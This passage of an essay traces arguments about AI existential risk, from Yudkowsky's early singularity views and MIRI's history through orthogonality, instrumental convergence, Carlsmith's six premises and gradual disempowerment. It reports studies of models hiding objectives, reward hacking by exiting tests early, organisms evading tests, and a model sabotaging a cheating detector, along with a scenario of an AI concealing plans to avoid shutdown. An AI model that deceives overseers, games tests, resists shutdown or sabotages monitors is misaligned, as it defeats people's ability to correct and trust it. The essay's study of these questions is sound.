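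The model's explanation was false, though there is no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human texts and to do addition in some other way. People could understand how it added quite well by looking inside the model, but would have misunderstood it if they had relied on its explanation. This is encouraging evidence that people can grasp a machine's reasons, but adding two small numbers is much simpler than planning a business. The researchers said that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

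An experiment at Anthropic came closer to the problem of unknown goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to avoid admitting this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded using interpretability tools and the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find the problem.

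Audits like this could reveal a system's goal, which people need to know to forecast its results. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the researchers who had planted the goal could confirm the answer. The model was also much less capable overall than the auditors. If auditors examine a superintelligence and find nothing, they will not know whether it has concealed a goal from them.

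### Letting machines argue in front of a weaker judge

Debate is a way to get help from strong systems without trusting any one of them. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Proponents hope that exposing a false argument is easier than making it convincing, so that a judge who could never have found the answer can still recognise the better case.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not, and had to choose between two answers.

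| Judge | Correct without debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 48% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 88% |

This large improvement suggests that people can evaluate some claims by a better-informed system without acquiring all its knowledge. The debaters' advantage, however, was that they had read a story. A human judge could have understood the same story, and a tool confirmed that quotations from it were genuine. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks closer to the situation Vinge had in mind, in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. On those tasks, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

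The weaker judge can also mistakenly reject a correct result. In The Conversation's *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results in OpenAI's October release. The model replied that the result was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. A judge that rejects whatever it can't follow is hard to fool, but it would also reject many true theorems.

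Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, rated both sides with Elo scores, and let the overseer work through a chain of intermediate models. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, 14% in a social deception game, 10% in a game of finding harmful code that a model had hidden in a program, and 9% in a war game. These rates fell further as the gap widened.

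These percentages depend on simplified games and on curves that may not extend to much stronger systems. The researchers could calculate them because they knew which side was honest in every game. Outside an experiment, an overseer who has been fooled may look the same as one who decided correctly, which would make the error impossible to count.

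## The Singularity Institute's turn to the problem of goals

If an overseer can't tell whether a machine has fooled her, she needs another reason to trust it, and the best one would be that it has the goals she wants it to have. Yudkowsky has spent most of his career working on how to build such a machine, but at first he wanted superhuman machines as soon as possible, whatever their goals.

### From hurrying the singularity to fearing it

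Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in a mailing-list post, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He said the essay tried to emphasize the "utter incomprehensibility" of minds greater than human ones and the futility of discussing life after the singularity. It also offered "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life.

Yudkowsky's reasoning was a kind of wager. If moral truths exist, a superintelligence will probably discover them and do what is right. If none exist, a world in which it kills everyone is no worse than the present one. The wager leaves out the possibility that a machine could learn what is right, or what people value, and not act on it. Much of his later work is about that possibility.

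By September 1998, Yudkowsky had noticed part of the problem. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart "for spare atoms". He nevertheless wrote that he would stay committed to the singularity even if the darker possibilities were 90% likely, and asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater.

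That December, Yudkowsky repeated his objection to building fixed values into an AI. He asked what would happen if the programmers got the values wrong or if two values conflicted. He meant these questions as reasons not to build in fixed values, but they are equally good reasons to study how to get the values right.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, for building a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and redesigns itself until it surpasses people. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could destroy all intelligent life in the solar system, and he thought a superhuman mind could prevent this. He was already arguing from the risk of extinction, but he saw AI as the protection against it. The plan also proposed a non-profit organisation to support the work.

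According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. Its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" departed from his 1998 position, and he explained the term in June 2001 in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

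Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He therefore ruled out any method that relied on the AI being slow-witted or believing something false, since such methods would eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. Vinge had likewise doubted that people could confine a superhuman machine, and had recommended amplifying human intelligence instead. Yudkowsky concluded that safety had to come from the machine's goals.

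Yudkowsky was still fairly optimistic. He thought selfishness was a product of evolution, which a designed mind need not share, and that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if a programmer had defined it wrongly. In late 2002 he decided the problem was much harder than he had assumed. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes when he realised he had to stop and admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." From then on he thought it reckless to build a self-improving AI before someone had worked out how to make it safe.

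### Dropping the word

The Institute kept "Singularity" in its name for another ten years, and from 2006 it ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University, an educational company that Kurzweil had co-founded. As part of the deal, the Institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. On 30 January 2013 it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013).

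The announcement also explained the choice of name. Researchers had told the Institute that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The new name was easy to spell and suited an organisation that was doing more technical research and had given up its conference and its rationality training courses. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described these changes in its work as a shift away from "movement-building".

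The Institute said that its mission was unchanged, though the renaming may look like a renunciation of the singularity. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, had already described that mission as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky published his long paper on the explosion in the same year as the renaming, about a decade after his argument had changed.

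Others avoided the word "singularity" for intellectual reasons. Yudkowsky advised readers to forget it, because it had picked up unsavoury connotations and his concern had little to do with Moore's law. Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people had used the word in many confused senses, and that it had acquired an almost millenarian air of technological utopia. Most of those meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he thought he could be clearer without it. He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, but devoted much more of the book to what goals a superintelligence would have.

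### The purpose put into the machine

The argument from misaligned objectives is older than the Institute. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), stated the argument's central worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He wrote that anyone who uses a machine that acts too fast for people to intervene had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

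A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, quotes Wiener's example of a machine that learns to win a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what a country wants, even a machine that works perfectly may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. Wiener's warning also depends on the machine's speed, because a badly described purpose is less dangerous when someone can stop the machine partway.

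Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation in *Science* later that year. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own, and that its intentions are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel was right that a machine doesn't acquire a will by magic, but Wiener's machine could do all its damage without one, through subsidiary intentions that follow logically from its instructions.

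### Different goals, similar means

Two claims turn Wiener's warning into an argument about superintelligence. One is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing diseases. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as an agent that would not stay intelligent for long because it wanted above all to be stupid.

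In 1998 Yudkowsky was sure that superintelligences would be ethical, so he would have rejected the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis establishes only that an intelligent machine could have terrible goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly objects that people defend this modest claim and then write as though they had shown that hostile AI was likely. Any reason to expect danger has to come from elsewhere, because the thesis only removes one reason for feeling safe.

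Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal-seeking system would try to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and keep its goals from changing, unless its designers took care to prevent this. He called these tendencies "drives", though he didn't think anyone would program them in. A system that plans well would develop them by itself, because it would usually achieve less if someone switched it off, limited its resources or changed its goal.

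The argument applies to systems that make plans about the wider world and represent themselves as part of it. Playing chess well is not enough to produce these drives. Ordinary chess programs do not resist being closed, because they only consider moves on the board.

### From a theorem to a catastrophe

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky has a sceptic describe an AI that someone asks to solve the Riemann Hypothesis. The AI turns the whole solar system into computing machinery and exterminates humanity in the process.

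Suppose an AI's only goal is to make it as likely as possible that it finds a proof, and that each additional data centre halves the chance of failure. One data centre gives a 50% chance of success and ten give 99.9%. An eleventh adds only about 0.05 percentage points. A person would stop long before this, because data centres use money, land and electricity that people need for other things. The AI's goal includes none of these, so it keeps taking more data centres for even a tiny gain.

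The mathematicians would eventually object. If the AI expects a 30% chance that they will switch it off once they learn of its plans, telling them cuts its chance of success from nearly 100% to about 70%. So it has a reason to keep quiet until they can no longer stop it, even though it doesn't hate them and nobody has told it to value its own survival. Finding a proof might not end the expansion either, because the AI could always use more computers to check for mistakes.

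The obvious fix is to add a penalty for resource use to the AI's goal. If each data centre counts as a loss of one percentage point, the AI stops after six, with a 98.4% chance of success. This works in the example because data centres are easy to count. In the real world, the AI might find some resource that its makers forgot to penalize, such as other people's computers.

The goal in the sceptic's example is dangerous only in a system that pursues it without limit and can overcome people who resist. A task is not dangerous just because it is very difficult.

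Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to such examples in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He thought the Institute had neglected what he called tool AI. A route-planning program displays a route and leaves the driving to a person, and a very intelligent system might work the same way. The AI in Yudkowsky's example would then print a proposal to dismantle Jupiter, and a person would reject it.

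This is a real alternative to building agents, but it depends on companies choosing it, and a system that has to wait for a person at every step gets much less done. A person who approves plans she can't understand doesn't provide much protection either.

### Badly specified and wrongly learned goals

Yudkowsky's sceptic imagines an AI that does exactly what its instructions say. A simple game has produced the same kind of failure. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described training a program to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for scoring points, expecting it to learn to win races. It found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, even though its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished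 the race.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on a game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program usually ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, which was what they had rewarded.

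Clark and Amodei could fix their problem by choosing a better reward. That would not have helped with the coin, because the reward was already correct and both goals led to the same behaviour throughout training. The researchers had to vary the levels, which they could do only because they could guess which wrong goal the program might have learned. This is harder with a system that learns from most of the internet, and harder still if the system knows it is in training and behaves well to keep a goal that its makers would remove.

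The distinction also exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's 2001 reply to the sceptic, which was that everyone who hears the story recognises the AI's behaviour as unfriendly. He thought that if an AI fully understood how people make such judgements, its designers might not need to make any compromises. But an AI could understand those judgements without acting on them, just as a con man may understand exactly why his victim would object and still go ahead.

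### What remained of the singularity

The argument from misaligned objectives depends on a machine being able to overcome human resistance. The singularity thesis was a reason to expect such a machine, and to think it might arrive suddenly. In a hard takeoff, a system too weak to do much harm might become impossible to stop within days, and a seemingly minor fault in its goals would become fatal. Gradual progress gives people more chances to find the fault, but the argument still holds if they miss it or repair it badly.

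In his 1996 essay, Yudkowsky told readers not to bother discussing life after the singularity. By 2008 he was predicting that a superintelligence would probably destroy everything people care about if its makers had not solved the problem of goals. He still didn't claim to know how it would do so, but someone who plays Deep Blue can also expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them.

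Like the spectator in the chess example, a forecaster may not know the stronger side's goal. Instrumental convergence is supposed to let her predict anyway that the machine will gather resources and resist being switched off. This is only a partial solution, because a machine might have little reason to take more resources if a few can fully satisfy its goal, and it could even have a reason to accept correction if its goal includes people's welfare.

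In 1998, Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a machine whose only goal was to make park benches. But people could build one by accident if they specified its goal badly or it learned the wrong one.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argued that the singularity thesis and the orthogonality thesis don't fit together. They reconstruct the case for danger from two premises:

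1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

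Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so a machine that far surpasses people should be able to do so too, which makes the orthogonality thesis doubtful. A machine with purely instrumental intelligence might be no more dangerous than a chess program that never considers anything off the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise that it needs electricity, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that a machine could realise these things but could not realise that some things are more important than winning.

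In a LessWrong post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Cannon asked readers to look for mistakes in the paper. The mathematician Häggström, who had read an earlier draft, published a detailed reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argues that thinking about electricity helps a machine to win, so a machine that is good at winning will think about it.

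Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could also think about ethics, but he doubts that this would change its goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge "better" by the number of paperclips, and since changing its goal would usually mean fewer of them, it would keep the goal it has. It would change its goal in exceptional cases, such as if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopted conservation as its goal, and promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

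On this view, the machine's goals determine which of its thoughts affect its behaviour. It can understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments, but this gives it no reason to stop unless obeying the commandments is one of its goals.

Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable goal such as making paperclips. The assumption would be false if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and it is very close to what the teenage Yudkowsky was counting on. Häggström doubts it but gives it some probability, so he thinks it reduces the risk without eliminating it. He adds that even if it holds, the true morality might not favour keeping people alive.

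Häggström makes the stronger case about validity, but Müller and Cannon are right to doubt that every intelligent system has a single fixed goal. People have many conflicting aims, and reflection often changes how they rank them. A trained network may be more like a person in this respect than like the paperclip machine. Reflection could lead it to surprising aims, though not necessarily to human ethics, since it would start from whatever aims training had given it.

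The practical disagreement is also smaller than it appears. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, but they reject the claim that such damage would come from superintelligence or a singularity.

### The case in 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, claiming that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, every person on Earth will die.

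Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from the risk that an AI will learn the wrong goals. They describe modern AI systems as grown instead of designed, because developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well and can't read its goals from those numbers. They compare this with human evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence would know what its makers had wanted but would care about it as little as most people care about maximising their number of descendants. It could probably get more of whatever it did want by using the planet's resources for something other than keeping people alive.

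They don't claim to know when this will happen or how the machine would win. They distinguish hard predictions from easy ones. For example, it is easy to predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, although nobody can say where each molecule will go. Their argument also doesn't require a long chain of machines designing better machines, if developers can reach superintelligence another way.

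The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training can produce unintended goals, but it is weaker evidence that the results will be fatal. No one was overseeing evolution to anticipate contraception or intervene when people invented it, whereas developers can test a system, look inside it and train it again. A machine's goals could also differ from the intended ones and still allow people to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that very few of the goals a machine might have would include flourishing humans. That may be true of all possible goals, but training doesn't select among them at random, and current models provide evidence about which ones it produces.

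On the point about testing, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. This argument still depends on something like a sudden gain in capability. Even if progress is gradual, there will be a first dangerous system, but it might differ so little from the one before that the earlier tests remain a good guide. If it is far more capable, or has been behaving well only because it was weak, the tests could be badly misleading. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this leaves unusually little room for error, but they are much more certain of failure than the argument justifies.

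Because they are certain, they want an international ban on building superintelligence, with monitoring of the most advanced chips and governments prepared to use force against a data centre that breaks the rules. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had told his supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if they lost.

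## Carlsmith's case for AI risk without a singularity

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster, partly because they expect the first dangerous AI to be very different from the systems that developers could safely test. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reached a much less certain conclusion, without assuming a sudden jump in ability, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so that critics could say which premise they disputed and by how much.

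### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, using a fairly accurate model of what they could do with power over people. An APS system could be worse than people at many other tasks, so it need not be a superintelligence.

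| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
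| 4. Some of them do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, so it doesn't have to kill everyone. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

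APS systems are expected to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. The third premise depends on how often this happens in practice. For example, an accounting program might steal money if it got the right password, but do no harm because it never gets one. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. He is less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, so he gives the premise only 40%.

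Carlsmith uses the same premise to answer the objection that nobody would use a machine known to be dangerous. He accepts that most visible faults will keep a product off the market, since few people would buy a cleaning robot that kills cats. But he worries about systems that behave well only while it serves their goals, and about companies that see the danger but go ahead because they expect a rival to.

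A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from the end of human control. Carlsmith expects people to respond to serious failures with product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But a warning may not be enough. Governments still haven't solved climate change, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about climate change in the 1980s.

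### Whether to multiply the premises

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers for their own probabilities, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. The lowest came from David Thorstad, the critic of explosive growth, and the highest from Nate Soares. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters the same questions. The table compares some of the answers, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expected APS systems by about 2030.

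| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
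| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith in the first premise, that people could build APS systems by 2070. He disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether those systems would be hard to align and whether they could permanently disempower everyone. Someone can therefore reject the intelligence explosion, accept the first premise, and still have to decide whether those systems would be dangerous.

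The superforecasters gave about twice the probability that Carlsmith did to the first three premises all being true. They were much more optimistic about what would happen next, because they expected people to contain the failures. They also doubted that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith replies that this is largely an ethical question, so he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

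The last two rows of the table illustrate an objection that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A person can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Forecasters are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and ten stages at 90% each come to only 35%. They may also judge later stages without fully taking into account that the earlier ones have already happened. If AI systems have just done a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment has turned out badly and governments have missed the warnings, which should make the next failure more likely. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

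Some of this gap may be justified, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for example if a system escaped during testing and nobody ever chose to deploy it. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. For the superforecasters, there is also the problem that multiplying the median answers doesn't generally give the median of their individual products.

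Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, since he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of six. His better reply is that a shorter argument can hide necessary steps. For example, "Someone builds a misaligned AI and it takes over" leaves out everything people might do to stop it.

Soares thought the argument should be reversed, so that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival requires five separate successes, each 80% likely, the chance of all five is 33%. This is a useful caution for anyone who finds a 5% risk reassuring, but it has the same weakness as Carlsmith's method, because the successes may depend on one another and some may not be necessary. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% estimate means being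 about 95% confident that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which the commenter thought was a lot of confidence.

Carlsmith doesn't defend the exact figure. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and low and high guesses for each premise gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%. The numbers are more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the risk. Even a 1% chance of permanently losing control of the future would be high.

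### Adding the singularity back

Carlsmith argues for AI risk without assuming a fast takeoff, a sudden break with past trends, one dominant AI or owner, an intelligence explosion, or a machine that improves itself. Many people think the case depends on such assumptions. Carlsmith separates the five ideas and doesn't rule any of them out, so his probabilities already include some chance of each.

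Accelerating change mainly affects the first premise. If it were certain that people could build APS systems by 2070, the product of the premises' probabilities would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. That premise looks much more likely now than it did in 2021, given how much of their own research AI companies already leave to AI. If APS systems arrived early, the third premise could also become more likely, because there would be less time for alignment research.

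An intelligence explosion, or any other fast takeoff, would mostly raise the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises, because people would have less time to correct failures and a small lead would matter more. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, if the chance of a fast takeoff is 25%, and the fifth premise has a probability of 70% in a fast takeoff and 30% in a slow one, its average probability is 40%, which matches Carlsmith's estimate. With his other numbers unchanged, the total risk is about 9% if takeoff is fast and 3.9% if it is slow. A fast takeoff would therefore more than double the risk, but most of the overall risk would remain even if a fast takeoff were ruled out.

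The incomprehension claim would make the third and fourth premises more likely, because people can't easily correct a fault they can't detect. Carlsmith already relies on a mild form of the claim. Engineers make bridges and aircraft safe partly by understanding the physical principles involved, whereas developers often know how to train a network without knowing how it works. He also expects the planning of a very capable system to become "alien and opaque" to people, even if they learn to read some of its internal workings. This view is close to the position Vinge retreated to in 1998, and much weaker than the claim that people can know nothing about such a mind.

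A system can cheat on its makers' tests without being cleverer than they are. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Ofria measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and pause their reproduction until it was over. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to reproduce quickly only some of the time, so that some of them still got through. The organisms were not incomprehensible, since Ofria worked out what they were doing, but he had to notice the problem first.

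The risk might be lower if people couldn't understand AI systems at all, because few companies would pay for a system whose behavior they couldn't predict. A system is more dangerous if people can predict it well in ordinary use, and therefore trust it, but can't predict it once it has much more power.

### The shift away from sudden takeoff

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) traced how the case for worrying about AI had changed before Carlsmith wrote his report. He argued that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depended on a discontinuity, a sudden jump in one system's capabilities. The jump was supposed to let a single AI overpower everyone else and to prevent people from solving alignment by trial and error. It also supported Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If progress is gradual, people should first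 see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had since argued that misaligned AI would be dangerous even without a jump. Adamczewski noted that such arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's, and that other people had moved to different dangers, such as misuse or war between great powers. A reader of his article explained why gradual progress might not remove the danger. A single AI has to be far ahead of the next most capable AI to take over the world by itself, but AI systems as a group only have to be far ahead of people to displace them.

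The same reader doubted the natural reply that people would fix misaligned systems while they were still weak, because an early system could be visibly misaligned, hard to fix and still "aligned enough" to be useful. Another reader agreed that a slower takeoff makes the problem easier, but was confident only that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough.

When people change their argument for a conclusion, they can seem to have decided on the conclusion first. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, considered this concern in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). He thought some explanations for the shift would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, but that a mere change of emphasis would not be. Carlsmith says that, for him, the basic argument has always been that advanced agents would be powerful and might have reasons to disempower people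 if their objectives were wrong. This is also a fair description of Wiener's worry, which did not involve an intelligence explosion, but it fits Yudkowsky's early work less well.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) later described how the problem could arise from ordinary training, without a network redesigning itself. They argued that a network might learn to deceive the people who reward it, acquire goals that carry over to new situations, and seek power to achieve them.

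*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) still uses the older version of the argument, including an intelligence explosion as a step when it reconstructs the case for risk from misaligned AI. Readers who meet the argument in this form could easily conclude that refuting the explosion refutes the whole case.

### Losing influence without a takeover

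Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control over the course of several years. The slower one arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. A police force, for example, can measure reported crimes more easily than crimes it has prevented. An AI that tries millions of strategies to reduce reported crimes may find that discouraging people from reporting them works better than protecting people. People would correct such problems at first. But as the systems became harder to understand, people would eventually depend on other AI systems to make the corrections, and those systems would have measurable goals of their own.

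Christiano's other scenario ends more suddenly. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would do well in tests because that is a good way to be given it. They would make themselves useful until a war or a cyberattack disrupted normal life. If enough automated systems then failed together, people might be unable to recover. He thinks a fast takeoff makes both problems worse, but he would be scared even if people had several years to respond.

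In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further and describe a risk that doesn't require AI systems to scheme, seek power or disobey orders. Governments and companies now have to pay some attention to ordinary people because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill most of these roles better, that pressure weakens. A company replaces its staff to save money, and a government comes to depend on taxes from automated companies. Each decision looks sensible to the person who makes it, but together they could leave people with little influence over the economy or the state.

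Carlsmith's 5% estimate doesn't include this danger, because his fourth premise requires systems that seek power in unintended ways. Solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent it either, because a perfectly obedient AI could still help its owner stop needing anyone else.

Losing power gradually leaves people more opportunities to change course than losing it in a few days. Voters could tax automated companies and share out the proceeds while they still had political power, and people could ask honest AI systems for advice on how to keep it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. However, Kulveit and colleagues claim only that stopping the process would take a great deal of research, regulation and cooperation between countries. They are probably right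 that competition makes this difficult, since a company that keeps people in jobs for their own sake would have higher costs than its rivals.

### Experiments on misaligned models

Carlsmith had little direct evidence for his third premise in 2021, because the systems available then could barely plan. More recent models can plan, and researchers have studied how a small fault in training affects the rest of a model's behaviour.

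In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave people. This wider misbehaviour did not appear when the training examples included an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of character would write such code, as well as how to write it.

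Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect using the company's own training tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. One method made a program exit early so that it appeared to have passed its tests. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12% of the time.

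Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks by itself. This is close to what Carlsmith means by a system that is superficially attractive to use. A company that tested the model only in conversation could have concluded that the problem was solved.

But the same experiment gives some grounds for optimism. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. An alarming fault therefore had a simple remedy, at least in a model whose developers knew what was wrong with it.

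In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems that carry out research had mitigated ten selected alignment failures. This is better evidence against the third premise than a single successful remedy, because it suggests that finding remedies could become faster and cheaper as AI improves. It also complicates the argument about fast takeoff. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as everything else, a shorter takeoff does not necessarily reduce the useful time for correcting mistakes.

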